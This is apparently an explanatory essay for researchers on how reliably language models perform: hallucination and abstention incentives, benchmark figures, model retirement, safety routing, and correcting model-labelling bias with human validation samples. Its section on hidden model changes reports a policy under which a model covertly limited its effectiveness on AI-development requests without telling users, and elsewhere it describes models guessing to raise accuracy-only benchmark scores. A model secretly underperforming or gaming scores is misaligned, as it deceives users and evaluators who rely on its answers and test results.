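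Agents have also become better at succeeding repeatedly at the same task, at least when they have plenty of computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five separate attempts at tasks in programming, mathematics and medicine, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. With high token limits, newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. These models come from the same period as many of Rabanser's, which supports the view that the two studies differ mainly in how they define reliability. But McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit revised answers, and in half of the main experiment told them whether each answer was right, so the agents had help that a researcher usually can't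 provide.

### What has changed since 2024

Doubts about whether scale brings reliability predate both studies. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 models from three families, with GPT-4 the most advanced model. It tested them on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting data, and asked each question in 15 ways. It also estimated how difficult people would find each question.

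Zhou and colleagues found that larger models and those with more post-training got more answers right, but most of GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor came on questions of medium or high difficulty. With few exceptions, users could not rely on the answers to even the easiest questions. The paper describes models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed at 3,913 + 92, then succeeded when the user wrote the sum slightly differently. Newer models also declined to answer much less often and gave wrong answers instead. The only clear improvement in reliability was that rewording a question affected the answers less, though some questions remained sensitive to wording.

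Newer models are much more reliable on easy text questions. The nine best models in Humanity's First Exam got all 16 attempts right in 83% to 97% of text-only families, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that earlier models failed. Reasoning before answering probably explains much of the improvement. Zhou's study left out models with sophisticated reasoning techniques. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a current model, got all 16 attempts right in only 2.2% of the families on mathematics and procedures with reasoning turned off, compared with 69.6% at high effort.

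People still can't tell in advance which easy questions a model will fail. Models were correct on 93% of attempts at the original questions that three of the four people had solved, but on only 89% of attempts at those that all four had solved. A researcher who checks only the cases that look difficult will miss many of the model's errors, so checking a random sample of all the cases is safer.

### Tasks without one right answer

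The Princeton and Google studies used tasks with known answers, so successes were easy to count, but much qualitative research has no known answers to check against. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), models repeatedly analysed the same collection of customer comments and reported the main themes. The paper measured "theme churn", which is zero when every run finds the same themes. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable of the models that produced enough valid answers, with a churn of 0.616, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.706. In a further test, Fable's churn rose from 0.552 with 100 comments to 0.726 with 5,000, so it was least stable on the large collections where researchers would most want help.

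Some of this variation is not error. Two sociologists who read the same 5,000 comments would probably group them differently, and both groupings could be defensible. But a sociologist can explain why a theme belongs and apply it to every comment, whereas a model that starts afresh on each run may replace the theme the next time. Later versions of Fable may also group comments more consistently, but the exam results can't establish that because all the exam's questions have right or wrong answers.

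## Wrong answers, confidence and knowing when not to answer

A plausible false answer does a researcher more harm than an obvious failure, because nothing prompts them to check it. Larger models have learned more facts, so they should make up fewer answers. But the number of false answers also depends on whether a model guesses or declines when it lacks the answer, and that seems to depend more on how developers train and score it than on its size.

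### Why pretraining produces false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

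Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. A pretrained model has learned that a date comes after "was born on", so if it has never seen a particular person's birthday, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but the user sees only one date, which will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

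The training text provides an estimate of how often this will happen. Suppose that one in five mentions of a birthday in that text is the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about one in five birthday mentions in further text of the same kind would then concern a birthday the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model with no post-training should get at least about one in five birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

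Their general result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible false ones. The misclassification rate is the share of statements someone would mislabel if they used the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. For unseen birthdays, this sorting is no better than chance, so the rate is near 50% and the first term is near 100%. The second term is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text.

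Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. To avoid false answers about unseen facts, a model needs a large δ, which means declining to answer far more often than the writers of its training text did. Post-training can teach it to do that.

A model with more parameters still can't learn a birthday that is missing from its training text. Adding more text can supply that birthday, but it also introduces new people whose birthdays are mentioned only once. Historians often ask about people and events that appear in only a few documents, so they should expect scale to help them less than it helps someone who asks about national capitals.

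Other false answers have causes that scale can fix. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found one.

### Why models still guess after post-training

Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guessing to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose data and methods that raise these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

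Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, so guessing is better than declining only if p > L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score, 10% likely to be right | 60% likely | 80% likely | A guess pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0% |
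| 1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses on a hundred questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, earns ten points on average, while a model that declines to answer them earns none. If each wrong answer loses a point, the model that guesses still earns ten points on average but loses 90, for a total of −80.

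Two small OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published with the paper, reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If the newer model had guessed on the questions it declined and got one in twenty right, it would have ranked first.

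Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decline when guessing would do harm. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). All four declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but with penalties of three and nine points they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. With a penalty of three, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong.

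The group also tested a simple remedy, having each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. This reduced false answers in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have had reason to reject it. The remedy may work less well on the newest models, since GPT-6.2 Astra repeated nearly all of its remaining errors on easy questions.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate can move separately

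The testing company Artificial Analysis measures both in AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models answer them without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the measures this way:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
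- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals together. It shows how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one.
- **Net score** is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave false answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

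Secondhand reports often misstate the hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, says that Google's model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but the figure is a percentage of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The figure also matches Carbon's rate with medium reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists that rate as about 4%, and the rate with high reasoning as 11%.

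The table compares four models on the current questions. The last two columns, and the figures marked "about", are calculated from the accuracies, rates and net scores published by Artificial Analysis.

| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
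| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer false answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. So better knowledge reduces false answers even when a model is no better at declining to answer. Researchers will usually care most about the last column, since it gives the chance that an answer they get is wrong.

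The best choice of model depends on what an error costs. Fable gets 21 more questions right than Carbon in every hundred, and about seven or eight more wrong. If one false answer does as much harm as three right answers do good, the two are roughly equal. Fable is better for a researcher who is looking for leads and will check them all, and Carbon is better for one who will paste the answers into a dataset unchecked. (Nobody should do that with either model, given that 7% of Carbon's answers are wrong.)

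### Scale or training to abstain?

Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score 59, 58 and 57 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, but their hallucination rates are 11%, 50% and 50%. If scale determined how often a model declines to answer, models of similar ability should have similar hallucination rates. The rates most likely differ because Google's post-training rewards declining more.

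A comparison with an earlier Google model supports the same conclusion. On the older version of the questions, Argon got 50% right, five points less than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Yet Argon scored 23 points higher on the general index, so the drop probably reflects right answers it withheld because its confidence was low, rather than a loss of knowledge. Abstaining loses some right answers when a model can't perfectly distinguish them from wrong ones.

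Very small models can also have low rates. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, and in June Artificial Analysis listed a model of about a billion parameters at 1%. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can easily decline, while one with a little has to determine whether that is enough to answer.

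In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The post argues that their size kept the largest models from learning to admit ignorance. Its own figures count against this, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are about equally large by its own guess, yet GPT-5.5's rate is more than twice as high.

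These figures and Carbon's 4.2% come from different companies and different questions, so they don't show that hallucination nearly disappeared in five months. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Argon's rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones. On the old questions, the rate for OpenAI's best model fell from 86% (GPT-5.5) to 51% (GPT-6 Astra). That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still guesses wrong about half the time when it lacks the right answer.

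The incentives have started to change. Artificial Analysis' index now weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%. For a model at Carbon's level, an extra guess raises the index only if it is at least about 58% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work in which a document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. If developers care about these scores as much as they cared about accuracy, models could quickly get better at abstaining, without much extra compute.

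### What the impossibility proofs prove

Some people argue that no improvement can be enough because hallucination is provably inevitable. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a result of this kind, defining hallucination as any disagreement between a model, treated as a computer program, and a function that gives the right answers. It shows that no model can learn every such function, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong.

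The proof uses a diagonal argument, of which a simple version goes like this:

1. Every language model is a program, so we can number all possible models 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can number all possible questions in the same way.
2. Let the right answer to question n be anything that none of the first n models outputs.
3. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and on every later question, and the same reasoning applies to any other model.

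This argument applies regardless of the amount of data or compute. But its second step chooses the right answers specifically to contradict the models, and nobody has shown that the argument applies to facts such as the date of a treaty or the boiling point of a compound.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. If it failed on every question longer than a million words, it would fail infinitely often, but hardly any user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes. Their proof gives little practical reassurance, though. It assumes no patterns in language that a model could exploit, so the data it requires could be far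 more than anyone will ever have.

The proof that hallucination is inevitable also depends on counting "I don't know" as a mistake, at least on some questions. If declining were always acceptable, a program that always declined would never hallucinate, which would contradict the result. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful counterexample, a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and declines everything else.

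An earlier proof, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, has a different limitation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the proof's framework has no prompts and no notion of truth apart from the training distribution. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

These proofs show that no model can answer every possible question correctly. They don't set a minimum for how often a model will answer researchers' questions falsely, and they don't rule out a model that declines the questions it can't answer.

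### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The classic example is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Many of the questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, invite a popular misconception. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned the misconceptions in their training text better.

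Post-training reversed much of this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after further training on people's ratings of answers.

Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find more such tasks and published eleven. In one, the model had to finish a well-known saying with a specified word other than the usual one. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the eleven tasks on a larger model than the contest had used. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. On six others it fell at first and then rose, so results from the smaller models alone would have been misleading for most of the tasks.

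Longer reasoning can cause a similar problem. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). In one task, they told a model that someone had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and asked how many fruits there were. The longer Claude models of the time reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant number in their answer. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better but sometimes applied a memorised solution to a problem that only looked familiar.

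The group had to design tasks specially to find this effect, and more test-time compute still helps on most tasks. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned, and the contest tasks on which larger models had done worse showed little decline with longer reasoning. So longer reasoning and larger models seem to fail for different reasons, and the failures of one can't be used to predict the failures of the other.

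Carbon's results suggest that the rate of false answers depends on the reasoning setting in current models too. Its hallucination rate is about 4% at medium and 11% at high, probably because longer reasoning turns some refusals into right answers and others into plausible wrong ones. Whether the higher setting is better depends on how many right answers it adds. A researcher who wants a model to decline more often could test a lower setting on questions with known answers before paying for a higher one.

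### Invented citations

A reference to an obscure article is the kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues describe. Surnames, journal names and the style of titles follow patterns, so a model can easily write a reference that looks right. But no pattern links a particular person to an article and its year, and the training text may mention that fact once or not at all.

Scale clearly helped reduce invented references early on. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews without search and checked 636 of the references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Of GPT-4's references to real works, 24% had substantial errors, such as a wrong author or date.

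Search changes which errors are common. A model that opens a page and copies its title is less likely to invent one, but it may cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't support. When Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with web search on medical questions, the sources it cited didn't support about 30% of its individual statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model scored only on accuracy can still raise its score by guessing when its search finds nothing.

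Both studies tested models that are now old, so their percentages are probably too high for current models. But problems with citations have outlasted those older models. In First Proof's mathematics test, GPT-6 Astra's solutions were correct more often than they were adequately cited. Voss cites an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms got their citations wrong more often than their answers.

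Invented citations also still reach finished work. According to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court fined two lawyers more than $110,000 over filings that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a review costing about AU$440,000 that contained fabricated academic references. Many more lawyers now use models and opponents have learned to check their citations, so the rise in court cases doesn't mean that models have got worse, but citations from better models still need checking.

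Even a low error rate per reference adds up over a whole paper. If a model invents one reference in a hundred, a paper with 40 references has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). A program can catch most of these by looking up each title or identifier in a library database. Checking whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because someone has to read the relevant passage.

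## Model replacement and valid research results

The last premise of the argument for planning around better models is that users will receive them. They mostly do, often without any say in it. That suits someone who wants help with an email. But a researcher who has measured how often a model invents references or misreads handwriting knows those error rates only for that model, which the company that runs it may replace before the project ends. A sociologist who labels half of a set of speeches with one model and half with its successor may report a difference between the models as a change in public opinion.

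### How long a model stays available

Developers offer models through apps such as ChatGPT and through an API, which lets a researcher's own program send requests to a chosen version. Versions usually stay available longer in the API than in apps, though not as long as they used to. The retirement dates below come from two OpenAI lists, *Deprecations* and a newer one, and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Each version's age is counted from the date in its name.

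| Version | API access ends | Age by then | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | October 23, 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. Models disappear from the apps even sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. It withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, restored it after paying users complained, and removed it again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

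Academic research moves more slowly than models are replaced. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) used five OpenAI models to label financial headlines and US congressional bills. The paper is dated December 4, 2025, and all five models will have shut down by January 14, 2027. If a journal took a year to review such a paper and a referee then asked for another 1,000 labels, the researchers would probably have to produce them with a different model. Researchers who have fine-tuned a model on their own hand-labelled texts lose that version too, because OpenAI shuts it down along with the original model. From January 6, even existing customers can't start new jobs on OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning platform.

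Retirement isn't always final. Anthropic admits that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". It keeps the parameters of its old models and hopes to make the models public again. It has kept Claude Opus 3 available on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. But researchers can't rely on a retired model becoming available again when they plan a study. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until November 9, 2027, so a two-year project that starts using it now may well outlast it.

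The official replacement is usually newer, but it may not be a leading model. OpenAI recommends that GPT-4o users move to GPT-6 Luna, the small model that got all 16 attempts right in only a quarter of the question families on Humanity's First Exam. Luna may well beat GPT-4o on most tasks, but it is less reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When the name stays and the model changes

The best-known evidence of unexpected changes comes from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who in 2023 compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. These marks would have broken any research software that ran GPT-4's output directly, even though they didn't mean the model had become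 worse at programming.

Developers now let API users request a dated version, which prevents most surprises of this kind, but perhaps not all. Ludwig and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling in which GPT-4o's results for the same prompt changed from month to month, with no announced change to the model. Many researchers also used to make answers repeatable by setting a model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, but Anthropic removed the setting from the API version it released in October 2026.

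In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would detect requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, according to the software developer Simon Willison. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that within days it apologised and dropped the secrecy. Under the original policy, someone testing how well Fable 5 did AI research could have recorded a weakness without being able to tell from the answers that Anthropic had put it there on purpose.

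AI companies now often redirect requests openly from one model to another. When a safety check flags a biology request to Fable, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5. Anthropic sends requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The apps switch automatically and show a notice, but API users have to set up the switch themselves. OpenAI also sends high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described ChatGPT moving paying users off their chosen model when a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive.

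These checks can affect research unrelated to weapons or hacking. They cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a text that a researcher wants labelled can trigger a switch to another model. Anthropic called the safeguards it launched with Fable 5 "deliberately conservative" and acknowledged that harmless technical work sometimes set them off.

Suppose a historian of medicine asks Fable whether each of 10,000 old newspaper articles is optimistic. The checks divert half of the articles on infectious disease to Opus and none of the others. If Opus would label six percentage points more of the same articles optimistic than Fable would, the share of infectious disease articles labelled optimistic will be three points higher than if Fable had labelled them all. If no switch were set up, the historian would get no labels for the diverted articles, and dropping them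 would distort the sample. Recording which model answered each request at least lets the historian see the problem.

Premise 4 therefore holds less well in biology and cybersecurity than in other fields. Companies add these checks because the models have become more capable, so a biologist may be sent back to an older model more often as the newest one improves. Anthropic says it is working on more precise checks, but it has also paused general release of new frontier models with no set end date, which is another reason not to count on getting them promptly.

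Even when researchers get the newest or most expensive model, it may do worse at their task. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer factual questions correctly than its predecessor, and judges slightly preferred Opus 5.5's office work to that of the more expensive Fable 5.2. Neither result shows that the newer or more expensive model is worse overall, but each would matter to someone who had chosen the older or cheaper one for that strength.

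### Why a replacement needs recalibrating

When a researcher uses a language model to measure something, such as how fearful a text is, the model is an instrument. A laboratory that replaces a thermometer measures the same samples with both the old and the new one, or checks the new one against a known temperature. Otherwise it can't tell whether a higher reading comes from a warmer sample or from the new thermometer. A new language model needs the same kind of check, because a better average score in the developer's announcement doesn't show how far off the model is on the researcher's own measurement.

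Language models can differ a great deal in how they measure the same thing. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models use a 1-to-9 scale to score fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in statements from congressional hearings. The models often agreed only moderately at best, even within the same family. They also bunched their scores around a few numbers. For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8.

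A political scientist who scored one election's advertisements with Llama and the next election's with another model could therefore find a rise in negativity even if the advertisements were no more negative. Models newer than those in this study may agree more closely, but a researcher would have to check.

Licht and colleagues found a partial remedy for the bunching. They averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of taking the most probable one. If a model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, the text scores 7.2 instead of 8. This method requires the model's probabilities, which anyone can read from an open-weight model but which commercial services often withhold.

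The same problem affects tests of people who work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) define a question's "AI floor" as the success rate of a candidate who hands in the model's own answer. If the floor is c and a candidate succeeds with probability P, the floor multiplies the question's information about that candidate's skill by 1 − c/P. For a candidate who would solve the human part of a question 75% of the time, a floor of 10% makes P 77.5%, and the question keeps 87% of its information. If a new model raises the floor to 60%, P rises to 90% and the question keeps only a third. Candidates' scores would go up, but the test would be much worse at telling them apart. Peh and colleagues therefore want test designers to use a fixed version of the model and to estimate the floor again after any change.

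A researcher who has to change models should run both on the same texts while the old one still works. With Anthropic's models, that may mean within 60 days of the retirement announcement. Comparing the outputs shows how far the two models differ, but the researcher also needs texts that people have labelled to tell which model is closer to the truth.

### Predicting what a model may already know

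Ludwig and colleagues offer a way to use models in research without knowing how they work. They distinguish two uses, each with its own requirement. In a prediction problem, the researcher uses text to forecast an outcome, such as whether a company's share price will rise after a headline. In an estimation problem, the model measures something in the text, such as whether the headline is good news, and the researcher studies how that measurement relates to something else.

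Prediction requires no leakage between the model's training data and the researcher's sample. A model trained on both a headline and the later share price may recall the outcome instead of predicting it, so its success is weak evidence that it can predict from new headlines.

The group tested for leakage by giving GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016. It completed 344 of them word for word. Hundreds of exact matches are hard to explain without memorisation, although some bills use such standard language that a model might guess the ending. When told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, GPT-4o still completed 330. With financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

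GPT-4o also predicted correctly whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time, which Ludwig and colleagues attribute to leakage. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues cite a clearer example from other researchers, who asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from autumn 2019 discussions with investors. It mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases.

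Formally, leakage depends on this quantity for each text:

(probability that the model trained on it, given that the researcher chose it) / (probability that the model trained on it) − 1

If a text has a 50% chance of being in the training data, and learning that the researcher picked it raises that to 90%, the quantity is 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8. It is zero if the researcher's choice gives no information about the training data. When it is positive for texts on which the model does well, the test overstates how well the model predicts.

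Researchers can avoid leakage by downloading an open-weight model and testing it only on documents that appeared after its release, or by using confidential records that no developer could have obtained. They can also draw a random sample from a complete collection, because random selection doesn't favour texts that the model has seen. But the conclusions then apply only to that collection. For example, a model that has memorised how often economics papers from 2000 to 2020 were cited will do well on a random sample of them, but may still fail on papers from 2027.

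Newer models can make leakage worse because developers train them on later text. Suppose an economist has headlines from January 2025 to December 2026. An open-weight model released at the end of 2024 can't have been trained on any of them, so all 24 months are usable for a test. One released at the end of 2025 leaves 12 months, and one released this month leaves almost none. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training text, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022. A newer, larger model may therefore be better at reading headlines but less suitable for testing whether they predict returns.

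Ludwig and colleagues advise against using closed models for prediction because their developers don't disclose the training data and may keep updating the models. This advice is sensible for past events, but researchers can use even a closed model to predict future events. They can save its predictions now and score them once the outcomes are known, as forecasting contests do. The disadvantage is having to wait for the outcomes.

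### Measuring with a model and correcting its errors

When a model is used only to measure something, leakage matters less but the model's errors matter more. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a researcher can safely use a model's labels unchanged in every possible study only if the model matches the human measurement on every text. Even a very accurate model can invalidate a particular study's results if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

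For example, suppose 10% of the bills from each party concern health. A model finds all of these but also wrongly labels 1% of Republican bills and 4% of Democratic bills as health bills. If both parties sponsored the same number of bills, the model is 97.5% accurate, but its labels produce a false three-point difference between the parties.

Ludwig and colleagues had each of their five models label 2019 headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts. In some prompts they told the model to act as a finance expert, and in others to think step by step. They then related the labels to share returns over the following days. The size and statistical significance of the relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and prompt. A researcher could try combinations until one gave the desired result, and an honest researcher who tried only one could not know whether its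 result was typical.

One solution is to have people also label a random subset of the texts, called a validation sample. The researcher uses this sample to estimate the model's error, then subtracts that error from the result.

Say a model labels 10,000 customer reviews and finds 30% positive. The researcher draws another 500 reviews at random from the same collection and has both the model and people label them. The model labels 31% of the 500 positive and the people 26%, so the model overstates the share by five points. The corrected estimate is

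30% − (31% − 26%) = 25%

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the 500 reviews and the model's bias is b, then

(standard error)² = m(1 − m)/10,000 + (d − b²)/500

where m is the share that the model labels positive among the 10,000. With 15% disagreement, this is 0.3 × 0.7/10,000 + (0.15 − 0.05²)/500 = 0.000316. The square root is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

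A better model might disagree with people on only 3% of reviews and overstate the positive share by one point. It would label 26% of the 10,000 reviews positive, and subtracting that point would again give a corrected estimate of 25%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 26% | 2.0 points | 500 |
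| First model, corrected | 25% | 1.8 points | about 600 |
| Better model, corrected | 25% | 0.9 points | about 2,400 |

The better model makes the estimate much more precise, but it still needs a validation sample to make the estimate valid. Without a correction, its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.4 points and a bias of one point, so a 95% confidence interval would contain the truth less than 40% of the time. Having the model label more reviews would make this worse. With 100,000 reviews, the interval would be so narrow that it would almost never contain the truth.

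It is safer to correct for the bias every time than to correct only when it is statistically significant. The 500 reviews give an estimate of the better model's bias with a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a significance test would usually miss a bias of one point.

A poor model can make the estimate less precise. In this example, if the model disagreed with people on more than about 18% of reviews, the corrected estimate would have a larger standard error than the 500 human labels alone, and the researcher would do better to ignore the model. (More refined methods avoid this by giving less weight to a less accurate model.)

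Comparisons between groups work the same way. The researcher runs one regression on the model's labels and another on its errors in the validation sample, then subtracts the second result from the first. (The plus sign in the paper's formula is a mistake; its text correctly describes subtraction.) Ludwig and colleagues tested this on bills that trained people had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and compared the results with those from the full set of human labels. Results from the model's labels alone were often badly biased, including those from models OpenAI released in 2025. The corrected results were close to unbiased for every model and prompt, and on average more accurate than results from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 human labels.

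This also solves much of the problem of model replacement. Two models may give quite different raw results, but both estimate the same quantity once a researcher has corrected them against human labels. When a company retires the first model, the researcher can run the second on the validation sample, use the existing human labels to work out its bias, and continue.

The method has limits that a better model won't remove. The sample has to be random, and it has to come from the collection under study, because a model that classifies modern reviews well may misclassify those of 1950. A sample of 500 is also too small for rare categories, since it will contain only about five texts from a category that makes up 1% of the collection.

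The correction also treats people's labels as the truth. If tired research assistants label carelessly, the researcher will correct a good model towards their mistakes. As models overtake ordinary coders on more tasks, validation samples will need labels from experts, or several careful readings of each text. Ludwig and colleagues reject defining a concept as whatever a certain model outputs. If 60% of the combinations of model and prompt show a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, a researcher using that definition has no way to choose between them. Ludwig and colleagues also apply this reasoning to simulated survey respondents, which can supplement a small sample of real people but not fully replace it.

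### Small open models or the strongest one

In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise social scientists to start with small, open models and validate them, mainly so that other people can repeat the work. A researcher can download an open-weight model, keep it unchanged for decades and share it with critics. Different chips and software may still occasionally change an answer, but no company can retire the copy or send its requests to another model.

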